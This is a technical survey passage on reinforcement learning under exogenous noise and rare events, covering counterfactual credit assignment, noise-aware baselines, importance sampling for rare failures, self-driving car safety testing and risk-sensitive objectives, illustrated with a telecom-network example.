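The two approaches agree on average. Fast repair has an average effect of −0.5 a day compared with ordinary repair under the same noise, which equals the difference between the advantages of the two kinds of repair. The counterfactual method assigns the whole loss to the day of the outage, whereas the advantage spreads it evenly over every day of fast repair.

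### Baselines that include the noise

Counterfactual reasoning can also speed up learning. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if the return that followed it was above a baseline, usually the value of the state, and less likely if it was below. Suppose an agent never rents the link and uses fast repair half the time, so its value is −2.25 a day. If a blackout happens on a day of ordinary repair, the return is −1,000, which is 997.75 below the baseline. The update then strongly discourages ordinary repair, which had nothing to do with the loss. Blackouts also happen on days of fast repair, so these errors cancel in the long run, but they slow learning.

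*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao et al., 2018) makes the baseline depend on the exogenous events. Given a blackout and no storm, the agent's average return is −1,000.25. The actual return is 0.25 higher, which is exactly the advantage of ordinary repair.

The new baseline doesn't bias learning, because any baseline $b$ that is independent of the action contributes nothing to the average update:

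$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, b = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

In one experiment, an agent assigned incoming jobs to one of two servers. A burst of large jobs could make a good assignment look bad. Including the sequence of arrivals in the baseline reduced the variance of the gradient estimates by a factor of 50 and raised the test reward by 33%. Only the agent with this baseline came close to the best policy, which is to send each job to the shorter queue.

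The method requires a record of the exogenous events, including those that came after the action. It can use these later events because the agent needs the baseline only in training, not to choose actions. The most efficient versions also need to repeat the same sequence of events several times, for example in a simulator. In early experiments, Mao and colleagues tried learning the baseline with a recurrent network instead and found no significant improvement.

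The baseline must also include only events that the agent doesn't influence. If it included outages, which happen only on days of fast repair, the baseline would match the return on outage days and the agent would learn nothing from the loss. On other days, the return from fast repair would be about 0.25 above the baseline, so the agent would learn to use fast repair every day.

Mesnard and colleagues developed a method for cases where nobody has listed the exogenous events. In their example, Alice plays badly in a soccer match but wins because of a strong teammate, Megan. An ordinary policy-gradient method would reinforce everything Alice did. In hindsight, however, the match shows how good Megan is, and a baseline that accounts for Megan's skill would give Alice almost no credit for the win.

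Their algorithm trains a network to summarize the whole run in a way that helps predict the return. A second network is trained to predict the agent's action from the summary, and training removes whatever information makes that prediction easier. The information left in the summary should describe the agent's luck.

In a simple task with noisy rewards, a standard policy-gradient agent did much worse as the noise increased, while the new method was largely unaffected. With very little noise, the new method did worse than before. Its summary still contained some information about the action, so the agent attributed part of its own effect to chance. In a harder task, the agent had to pick up a key early to earn 1 point at the end. In between, it collected apples worth either 1 or 10 points each, depending on the episode. A standard agent needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of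 opening the final door, and the new method learned much faster.

In both tasks, the noise affected every episode. Blackouts are much harder to learn about this way, because an agent would typically have seen only about two after five years. It is better to record rare events explicitly.

### Different noise, same data

The counterfactual test depends on an assumption that ordinary data cannot confirm. Suppose blackouts have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under either kind of repair. If a single random draw determines whether there is a blackout, then a blackout on a day of fast repair would also have occurred with ordinary repair. If each kind of repair has its own independent draw, ordinary repair would have avoided that blackout 99.9% of the time. Both models give the same transition probabilities, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Both also satisfy the definition of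 an exogenous MDP, which concerns only probabilities. Choosing between them requires knowledge of the mechanism, such as evidence that a transformer failed in the next province.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) illustrates the problem with an example that has four possible next states. Changing the action leaves the observed state equally likely and makes another state less likely, yet one noise model implies that this less likely state would have occurred instead. The paper recommends a noise model that rules out such results. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that many other models also fit the data, and calculates a range for each counterfactual probability. Without assumptions beyond the data, the range can be as wide as 0 to 1, so the paper adds two assumptions to narrow it. *Robust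 Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the approach to transition probabilities known only within intervals.

The transition probabilities alone allow any value from 0 to 1 for the blackout, but only one value for the outage. Ordinary repair never causes an outage, so it would have avoided the loss under every noise model.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) presents a complete learning method based on counterfactuals. The method replays a run with some actions replaced by choices from a baseline policy, and compares the returns. To divide the credit among many actions, it averages each action's contribution over different sets of replacements, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

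One test of the new method used a 100-step task in which the first action leads either to a branch where the last action determines the reward or to one where a coin flip does. Several older methods did as well or better without extra noise, but the new method outperformed all ten alternatives, including PPO, when every reward had substantial noise. The amount of credit also depends on the baseline policy. In a task where the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door, the steps after the door received credit relative to a random policy but almost none relative to a policy that already took the right route.

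The method draws fresh noise whenever the replay reaches a different state or action. In the network, this assumes that blackouts occur independently under each kind of repair. After a blackout on a day of fast repair, a replay with ordinary repair would almost always have no blackout, so the method would attribute the blackout partly to fast repair. These errors average out over many days, so the agent could still learn the right policy, but its explanation of that day would be wrong. Modeling the blackout as a separate variable and keeping its noise fixed in the replay corrects this.

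### Learning from lucky runs

Some agents learn by imitating successful runs, without estimating advantages. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict each action in a recorded run from the current state and the return that followed. The user then specifies a high return, and the agent picks an action that tended to precede such returns.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this fails when the return depends on chance. In its example, the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or choose between two gambles, and all three actions are equally common in the data. One gamble has a 50% chance of paying 1 but averages −2.5. Of the runs that earned 1, two-thirds took the guaranteed reward and one-third took this gamble. When asked for a return of 1, the agent copies these proportions and averages −0.17. More data would not help, because selecting the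 runs that earned 1 removes all the gamble's losses.

In the communications network, such an agent would choose the worst of the four policies. The highest possible return for a day is +0.5, which requires fast repair, no link and no disaster. An agent asked for that return would choose fast repair without the link every day.

Paster and colleagues propose a remedy called ESPER. It sorts the runs into groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help to predict the environment's next move. It then replaces the return of each run with the average for its group, so that lucky and unlucky runs of the same behavior count equally. They compared it with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, an established method that learns action values from recorded data. The best possible average score in each task is 1:

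| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent moves | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER doesn't allow for random rewards, and that it can mix up two different behaviors with the same average return. In their own method, the agent learns a summary $z$ of how each run continues, subject to two constraints:

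$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0 \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict another, and $h_t$ is the history so far. The summary may therefore describe what the agent goes on to do, but not whether it gets lucky. The agent estimates the average return for each of many summaries and follows the one with the highest. Given a choice between a certain return of 10 and a 1% chance of 100, a Decision Transformer asked for a return of 100 would gamble and average 1, while the new method should take the 10.

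One test offered a choice between a good option that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad option that gives the same reward with probability 0.1. The recorded agent had picked the good option only 10% of the time, so both options were equally common among the successes. An agent that imitated the successes therefore chose at random and averaged 0.5, while the new method came close to the best possible average of 0.9. In a game where the agent slips on ice, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain imitation when most of the recorded actions were poor, but the new method still learned a reasonable policy.

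Yang and colleagues prove that the agent will earn the average return it expects if the data contain every reward and transition at its true frequency and learning introduces no errors. The data condition is hard to meet for rare events. If a record of fast repair happens to contain no outages, removing luck from the summary will not reveal the risk of one.

### Language-model agents that misread a failure

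Many agents based on language models learn without changing the model itself. After a task, the agent writes down a lesson, which it can look up when it faces a similar task. If it has misunderstood why it failed, it may store bad advice. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules prohibit. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again, even though the payment would have failed in any order.

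Zhu and colleagues asked annotators to check the lessons that models drew from retail customer-service tasks with at least one failed attempt. When agents reflected on their own runs, 22% of the lessons endorsed a mistake. This fell to 5% when two models each attempted a task twice, a third proposed lessons from all four runs, and the first two had to approve those lessons. Comparing the runs is a rough substitute for a counterfactual, since it shows the results of different actions on the same task.

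They also measured the effect of bad lessons on selected new tasks, with 60 runs under each condition:

| Stored lesson | Repeated the mistake | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

All these runs used one model, MiniMax-M2.1, so the rates may be different for stronger models.

Other researchers are building tools that find the cause of a failure from an agent's transcript. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error makes the system fail. The correct answer for every transcript is such a step, so a tool cannot answer that a server crashed and the agents did nothing wrong. *HPFA* (2026) criticizes existing methods for not explicitly modeling how agents, steps and environmental factors depend on one another.

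Even when an agent is at fault, the step that caused the failure can be hard to identify. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, note that later steps inherit an earlier mistake and can look worse than the mistake itself. Rafi (2026), in *FALAT*, comes closer to a counterfactual test by checking whether correcting a step would have been enough to produce the expected outcome. Standard benchmarks are of limited use for such tests. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail, needed a purpose-built environment because standard benchmarks don't provide the observations an agent would have received under other circumstances.

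Training can also penalize an agent when a tool fails in one run but not in the others. *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) explains that Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method, compares the rewards of several runs of the same task. Suppose 11 of 12 runs earn a reward of 1, and the other earns 0 because a search tool timed out. That run is about 0.92 below the group average, so training discourages its actions, including a good search. If the tool had been down for all 12 runs, they would all have earned 0 and the comparison would have penalized none of them.

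Some training methods treat the tool's output differently from the agent's actions, but this doesn't fully separate the agent's choices from chance. *Agent-as-Tool* (2025) masks tool output during training, yet the reward still depends on the final answer, which can be wrong because of a bad search result. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) trains agents to imitate successful runs that include failed attempts. It leaves out the erroneous actions but keeps the error messages and the recovery, so that the model learns to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. This still requires deciding which actions were erroneous, and a correct call to a broken tool can look like a mistake.

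Penalizing an agent when a tool fails is sometimes appropriate. If a tool fails on 5% of calls and will be just as unreliable in deployment, the lower reward reflects a real drawback of relying on it. But if a temporary fault on the training servers caused the failure, the penalty teaches the agent nothing useful and may lead it to avoid a good tool. Developers who record such faults could include them in the baseline, provided the agent's own calls did not cause them.

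## Learning about rare events that happen whatever the agent does

An agent can learn from rare events only if its records contain some, and often they contain none. At a probability of 1 in 1,000 a day, the chance of at least one storm in $n$ days is $1 - 0.999^n$, which reaches 90% after about 2,300 days, or more than six years. Even then, a single storm is weak evidence of how often storms come. To estimate a small probability $p$ to within 10%, with 95% confidence, an agent needs about

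$$N = \frac{1.96^2}{0.1^2\,p} \approx \frac{384}{p}$$

observations. For the storm, that is 384,000 days, or more than 1,000 years. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) treats this as a different problem from having too many variables, and adds that rarity also makes it hard to tell how a change of policy would affect the outcome.

### Raising the probability in a simulator

No policy brings storms sooner, but a simulator can. Importance sampling draws rare cases more often than they occur and reweights them so that averages stay correct. If the true probabilities are $p$ and the simulator uses $q$, then for any quantity $h$,

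$$\mathbb{E}_p[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[h(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right],$$

and the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is the weight of case $x$.

Take a network agent that always rents the spare link, and leave blackouts and repairs aside. It pays 0.5 on an ordinary day and 100.5 on a storm day, for an average of 0.6. The simulator can produce storms at any rate:

| Storm probability in the simulator | Weighted cost of a storm day | Weighted cost of an ordinary day | Variance |
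|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (the true rate) | 100.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.1675 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 50.0 | 24.6 |

The average is 0.6 in every row. At a storm rate of 0.1675, every simulated day gives exactly the right answer, so one day would be enough. At a rate of 0.99, the estimate is noisier than with no adjustment, because the few ordinary days have very large weights.

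The best rate for simulating storms equals the storm days' share of the average cost, which is 0.1005 out of 0.6, or about 17%. This rate depends on the policy. Without the link, ordinary days cost nothing, so the best simulator would produce a storm every day. Someone who knew the share exactly would have little need for the simulator, so practical methods start from a guess and improve the sampling rate and the value estimate together.

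### The 2008 model

Frank and colleagues built such a method for reinforcement learning. They write the transition probabilities as a mixture:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = (1 - \varepsilon(s))\, f(s' \mid s, a) + \varepsilon(s)\, g(s' \mid s)$$

With probability $\varepsilon(s)$, a rare event occurs and the next state comes from $g$, which does not depend on the action. Otherwise the next state comes from $f$, which does. For a given policy $\pi$, a set of states $T$ is a *rare event state set* if three conditions hold:

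1. No action leads into $T$ through $f$, from any state.
2. The environment can force a transition into $T$ through $g$, from at least one state.
3. Replacing $p$ with $f$ changes the value of at least one state by a large amount: $|V^\pi_f(s) - V^\pi(s)| \gg 0$.

The blackout meets all three conditions. The outage fails the first because fast repair leads to it. The storm qualifies even though the link reduces the loss on the same day. The conditions restrict only the transition into the storm state, so the reward $r(s, a, s')$ may still depend on the action.

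Their algorithm, REASA, estimates the value of a fixed policy. It builds on temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves the estimate $V(s)$ a little towards $r + \gamma V(s')$ after every step. REASA starts with a rare-event rate $\hat\varepsilon(s)$ of one half and repeats the following:

1. The simulator decides whether a rare event occurs, using $\hat\varepsilon(s)$, and produces the next state and reward.
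2. The algorithm sets the weight $w$ to $\varepsilon(s)/\hat\varepsilon(s)$ after a rare event and to $(1-\varepsilon(s))/(1-\hat\varepsilon(s))$ otherwise.
3. It moves $V(s)$ towards $w\,(r + \gamma V(s'))$.
4. It updates running estimates of how much rare events, $T(s)$, and ordinary transitions, $U(s)$, contribute to the value.
5. It sets $\hat\varepsilon(s)$ to $|T(s)|/(|T(s)| + |U(s)|)$, but keeps it between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ for some small $\delta$, so that no weight grows without limit.

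Each event therefore occurs in the simulator roughly in proportion to how much it contributes to the value. Frank and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the true values under mild assumptions.

The first test of REASA used random chains of ten ordinary states and one rare state, which the process entered with probability 0.001. The rare event had an average reward of 10,000, compared with about 1 for other transitions. Ordinary TD learning was given 2,300 steps for every step REASA took, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the rare event at least once. REASA was still more accurate. It also nearly matched ASA, an older algorithm that needs the full transition model and control over every transition probability, whereas REASA adjusts only the rare-event rate.

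The other test used the ten-city telecommunications network. The policy started with a tree of nine links and added capacity to busy ones, but never built a spare link. REASA settled on a daily failure probability of 0.155, compared with a true value that Frank and colleagues give as 0.00896. At 0.155, each link fails about once every 54 days. (The task's stated rate of one failure per link every 1,460 days would give about 0.0061 for nine links, whereas 0.00896 fits a rate of one every 1,000 days.) REASA's estimate settled quickly, while the TD estimate fluctuated widely and reached the same value only in much longer runs. This difference matters because calculating traffic routes for each simulated day takes a lot of computation.

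### When a link failure stops being a rare event

The event in this model does not depend on the agent's current action, but $\varepsilon(s)$ and $g$ depend on the state, which earlier actions affect. Independence from the current action is a weaker requirement than the one for an exogenous process, whose next state depends only on its own current state. In the ten-city network, for example, the agent cannot influence whether a particular link fails, but it decides how many links there are. If each link fails once in 1,000 days, nine links give a 0.9% chance of some failure on a given day, and eighteen give 1.8%. Building spare links makes failures more frequent but much less harmful.

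The third condition also makes the definition depend on the policy. This caused trouble when Frank and colleagues combined REASA with SARSA, a standard algorithm for learning action values, to improve a policy. On the ten-city task, the combination did no better than SARSA alone, apart from slightly lower variance. The agent first learned to build very large networks and then to prune them. In a highly connected network, a broken link causes no loss of traffic, so for most of the training no failure met the definition of a rare event, and the agent learned nothing from the extra failures.

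*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies a task where the rare events stay important throughout. A network operator runs a mobile user's computing job on a nearby server, moves it as the user moves, and can keep a backup elsewhere. Servers fail with probability 0.01 per time slot whatever the operator does, but a backup on a different server avoids the penalty for a failure. The paper turns REASA into a form of Q-learning. Because failures don't depend on the operator's actions, the algorithm can track their contribution for each state, without separate records for each action. With nine access points, this takes 360 entries instead of 32,400.

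In one state of that problem, the learned value was −15 with a backup on another server, −75 with no backup, and −81 with a backup on the same server as the job. On a smaller problem, the new algorithm had a lower average cost than ordinary Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning could also use backups, but it was trained with failures only at their natural rate and learned something close to a random policy. Noise in its estimates is a likely reason. A failure cost 4,000, while an ordinary delay cost between 2 and 10. With a learning rate of 0.05, one unweighted failure moves an estimate by 200. If the simulator produces failures half the time, each has a weight of 0.02 and moves the estimate by 4.

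### Learning the policy and the sampling rate together

REASA and its successor both need a list of the rare events. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, require only a simulator with adjustable settings, such as wind speed or friction. Their algorithm alternates between two updates. One improves the policy, using a gradient estimate from each run $\tau$ multiplied by the weight $p(\tau)/f_\psi(\tau)$, where $\psi$ stands for the settings. Rare events can bring much larger penalties than normal ones and affect different parameters of the policy, so this update uses a variant of Newton's method that adapts the step size separately for each parameter. The other update changes the settings to make the gradient estimate less noisy:

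$$\min_\psi\; \mathrm{trace}\;\mathrm{Cov}_{\tau \sim f_\psi}\!\left[\frac{p(\tau)}{f_\psi(\tau)}\, \hat\nabla J(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\hat\nabla J(\tau)$ is the unweighted gradient estimate, and the trace is the sum of the variances of its components. Ciosek and Whiteson prove that the policy converges to a local optimum under standard assumptions. A poor choice of settings slows learning but does not prevent it.

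One experiment used the mountain-car task, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. If the car performed equally well in both conditions, these rare episodes would account for about 91% of the expected penalty. OFFER learned to produce rare episodes about 80% of the time when the agent could see which condition it was in, and about 90% when it could not. An agent that used only the policy update, and encountered rare episodes at their true rate, improved in normal episodes but made almost no progress overall. The agent trained with OFFER succeeded overall but learned more slowly in normal episodes, at least at first.

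In this task, a single draw at the start of the episode decides whether the rare event occurs. Events that can occur at every step are harder, because the weight of a run is a product with one factor per step. Suppose 97% of real months have no storms, but a simulator gives each of 30 days a 50% chance of one. The simulator would almost never produce a month without storms, and any such month would have a weight of about a billion.

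Researchers have also tried other ways to choose the settings. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) fits a statistical model that predicts the return from the policy and the settings, and uses it to pick the next pair to simulate. In *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) choose the settings that should make the next update improve the policy most, rather than aiming to reduce noise. The best sampling rates are hard to find because they depend on the best policy, which nobody knows at the start. *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (2025) addresses the same problem for optimization in general.

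Sampling events by their share of the value has a drawback when the agent must choose between actions. With the link and ordinary repair, the communications network costs 1.6 a day, of which blackouts account for 1.0 and storm losses for 0.1. A simulator that set a separate rate for each event this way would produce blackouts on about 63% of days and storms on about 6%. Those rates are sensible for estimating the budget, but simulating more blackouts doesn't help the agent decide whether to rent the link. OFFER has a similar problem, because blackouts add noise to the gradient even though their average contribution is zero. Removing the blackout losses from the reward first, or including them in the baseline, would let the simulator concentrate on storms.

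### Testing self-driving cars against dangerous drivers

The largest recent applications test finished driving software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, apply importance sampling to the behavior of the other drivers. They begin with a traffic model based on real driving data. To make it produce realistic crashes, they let simulated drivers occasionally overlook one of their six nearest neighbors and adjust the probabilities of these errors until the mix of crash types matches real statistics.

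At each moment, the simulator gives every nearby vehicle a score. For each possible maneuver, it multiplies the maneuver's natural probability by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash, and adds up the results. The vehicle with the highest score becomes more likely to do something dangerous, while the others behave naturally. Because only one vehicle changes, and only at critical moments, most factors in the weight equal 1, which helps keep the products manageable. However, the crash estimates come from a model of human driving, so a maneuver that people handle easily but the tested car does not could receive too few samples.

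The tested car influences its own exposure to danger. If it lingers in another driver's blind spot, that driver is more likely to cut in. The other drivers' maneuvers are therefore independent of the car's current action but not of its earlier ones, like the failures in the 2008 model. A test that placed the car directly in front of a dangerous driver would measure its reactions but not its ability to avoid dangerous situations. Liu and colleagues use a separate set of fixed scenarios to test reactions, and let the car drive freely when they estimate its crash rate.

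In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe crashed 0.00301 times per mile, or about once every 330 miles, which is roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The system also failed 8 of 14 basic competency tests. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes about 3,500 test episodes, which took around 936 hours.

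One crash per 330 miles is hardly rare. If each mile counts as a separate trial, about 128,000 miles of ordinary simulation would be enough to estimate the rate to within 10%. The same estimate for a car as safe as the average human driver would take about 128 million miles, so the method should save the most simulation for cars that safe. Dangerous drivers are also only part of the problem. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

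Other methods learn how to produce the disturbances. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats the probability of a failure as a value that reinforcement learning can estimate. If the reward is 1 for reaching the failure and 0 for everything else, the undiscounted value of the starting state is the probability of failing. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, train a sampling distribution that depends on the current state, because earlier adaptive methods do not scale well to long runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply importance sampling to a different source of risk, the agent's own random actions, and estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion.

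*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticizes rare-event simulation for relying on simplified random models, which can make the simulated traffic unrealistic. Importance weights correct only for the difference between two sets of probabilities inside the simulator, not for any mismatch between the simulator and real traffic.

### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Without a suitable simulator, an agent can try to infer the size of extreme losses from the moderately large ones it has seen. Extreme value theory justifies this for many distributions. Above a high enough threshold $u$, the excess $x$ of a loss over the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

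$$P(\text{excess} \le x) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets the heaviness of the tail. When $\xi = 0$, the formula becomes the exponential distribution. The average excess is finite only if $\xi < 1$. The probability of a large excess is very sensitive to $\xi$. With $\sigma = 100$, an excess of more than 1,000 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 if $\xi = 0$, but 1 in 36 if $\xi = 0.5$.

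A low threshold leaves more data to fit, but the approximation may not hold there, while a high threshold leaves very few losses. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) and its successor, *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), point out that each new policy a learning agent tries has its own distribution of losses, so the algorithm has to choose the threshold again each time, without human help. *EX-DRL* (2024) uses the same kind of tail to model large losses in financial hedging.

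NS, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023). Their agent, EVAC, learns a distribution of returns for each state and action, replaces the worst 4% with a fitted Pareto tail, and picks the action with the best average return in the worst cases. In one task, a running robot had a 5% chance of a penalty of 50 on any step where it exceeded a speed limit. EVAC broke the limit on 3% of steps, compared with 17% to 41% for three other risk-averse agents, and earned nearly as much reward as the best of them. With a walking robot, EVAC exceeded a tilt limit 3% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for the other agents, but earned less than a third of the highest reward.

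These robots could avoid the penalties entirely by slowing down or staying upright, so the experiments concern risks that the agent causes. The method fits losses in the same way whatever their origin, but it would be a poor choice for the blackouts in the network example. A loss that is always either 0 or 1,000 does not have the smooth tail that the theory requires, and an agent that has seen only small losses has no basis for predicting a jump to 1,000. The method would be better suited to storms of varying severity, provided the worst storms are larger versions of the common ones.

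### What the simulator cannot supply

Simulating more storms shows what they do to the network, but not how often real storms come. REASA takes the true rate $\varepsilon$ as given, so any error in that rate makes the weights wrong too. If storms really come once in 2,000 days, the link is not worth its rent, but an agent that assumes a rate of 1 in 1,000 will rent it anyway. Further simulation will only make the wrong estimate more precise. In a problem this simple, though, one can recalculate the costs for other rates without running the simulator again.

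Frank and colleagues suggest learning the rate of rare events from data but expect this to be difficult in practice. Liu and colleagues can calibrate their traffic model because human drivers collectively crash often enough to provide good statistics. Many operators have no such records, and *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) notes that the real-world distribution is usually not known explicitly. When operators cannot determine the rate from the records they have, the agent needs a way to act without knowing it.

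The simulator must also be able to produce the event. Importance sampling is correct only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever $p(x)h(x)$ is nonzero, so an event missing from the simulator contributes nothing to the estimate at any setting. OFFER can find which combinations of known settings are dangerous, but it cannot add a setting the developers left out.

A simulator also has to model the connections between events correctly. Suppose half of all storms also cut power to the spare link, making it useless. The link then saves 0.45 a day, less than its rent, instead of 0.9. If the simulator treated storms and power failures as independent, renting the link would still appear worthwhile, however many storms were simulated.

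## Objectives that penalise bad outcomes as well as low averages

The agents described so far maximise average return, so the loss from a storm is weighted only by its probability. An operator who could not survive a loss of 1,000 may want to give it more weight. Risk measures do this by turning the distribution of returns into one number that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

Suppose the rent for the spare link rises from 0.5 to 2 a day, and leave blackouts and repairs aside. Each day there is still a 1 in 1,000 chance of a storm, in which the agent loses 1,000 without the link or 100 with it. Including rent, the agent loses an average of 1.0 a day without the link and 2.1 with it. An agent that maximizes average return would give up the link, but a more cautious one might keep it.

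### Four objectives

The oldest of the four main objectives subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The idea of penalizing variance comes from Markowitz's theory of investment portfolios. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, credit Sobel and White with the foundational work on applying it to sequential decisions. The formula is easy to interpret, but it penalizes unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones.

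Howard and Matheson introduced exponential utility to MDPs in 1972:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is negative, each extra unit of loss counts for more than the one before. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the formula is approximately $\mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)$, where the second term penalises variance. As $\beta$ becomes more negative, the result depends mostly on the worst outcomes.

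Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev put it in a convenient form in 2000:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_y \Big\{ y - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-G)^+\big] \Big\}$$

Here $(y-G)^+$ is the amount by which the return falls short of $y$, or zero if it doesn't. The best $y$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, the highest return within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.

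Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk without using the return at all. The designer marks certain states as error states, such as an explosion in a chemical plant, and the risk of a policy $\pi$ is the probability of ending up in one:

$$\rho_\pi(s) = P(\text{the run reaches an error state} \mid s_0 = s)$$

The agent maximizes its average return while keeping the probability of an explosion below a chosen limit. A large negative reward for explosions would also discourage them, but the designer could not tell from it how likely they still were. The designer would also have to choose a number to represent the harm of an event that could kill people.

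For the spare link, the objectives give these results, with the loss of 1,000 as the error state:

| Objective | Without link | With link |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Mean minus variance, $\lambda = 0.01$ | −11.0 | −2.2 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = -0.001$ | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = -0.005$ | −27.5 | −2.1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −100 | −12 |
| Probability of the error state | 0.001 | 0 |

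Only the average return and the milder exponential utility favor giving up the link. Changing $\beta$ from −0.001 to −0.005 raises the weight of an unprotected storm, relative to an uneventful day, from $e^1 \approx 2.7$ to $e^5 \approx 148$, which reverses the choice.

Which policies count as dangerous can also depend on the objective. In a grid world that Geibel and Wysotzki studied, a policy that heads straight for the error states has no more variance than one that heads straight for the goal. Every policy in that grid world also has the same worst possible return, so planning for the worst case would not distinguish these two either.

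### Equal scores for different causes

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "law-invariant" for a risk measure that depends only on the probability distribution of the return. The plain average, mean minus variance, exponential utility and CVaR are all law-invariant. If two agents have the same distribution of returns, each of these measures gives them the same score, whatever caused their losses.

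For example, suppose two agents each manage a network in a region without storms. The first uses ordinary repair and loses 1,000 in every blackout. The second has a generator that protects it from blackouts and costs 0.5 a day. It recovers that 0.5 by using fast repair, which sometimes causes an outage. Both agents have a return of −1,000 on one day in 1,000 and 0 on all other days, so both have a CVaR of −100 at the 1% level. Yet only the second agent could have avoided its losses of 1,000 by changing its repair method.

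A measure could score the two agents differently only if it depended on the events behind the returns. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a minimal example, which adds the payoff in one particular case to the average payoff. Under this measure, two bets that each pay 10 or 0 with equal probability, but in opposite cases, score 15 and 5. A designer could similarly give extra weight to losses on outage days.

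The probability of an error state depends on the states a run visits, so the designer can define errors by their cause if the state records it. The two agents have the same risk if every network failure is marked as an error, but different risks if only outages are. In Geibel and Wysotzki's tank-control problem, the agent has to keep a tank's level and chemical concentrations within limits although the inflow is random. Exceeding those limits counts equally towards the risk whether the cause is a badly chosen outflow or a surge that no controller could have handled.

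### Learning with a variance penalty

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on Bellman equations, which express the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The error probability can be treated as a value, like the failure probabilities in rare-event simulation, so it also has a Bellman equation, and a variant of Q-learning can minimize it.

Variance has no equally simple equation. Many methods train a second network to estimate it, and errors in that network can lead to a worse policy. Panda and colleagues instead use easily computed statistics to estimate how much the agent's value estimates vary. They prove that learning converges as long as the penalty stays bounded, even if it is a poor estimate of the variance. This guarantee is weak because the agent may converge to a policy that is best for the estimated penalty but not for one based on the true variance.

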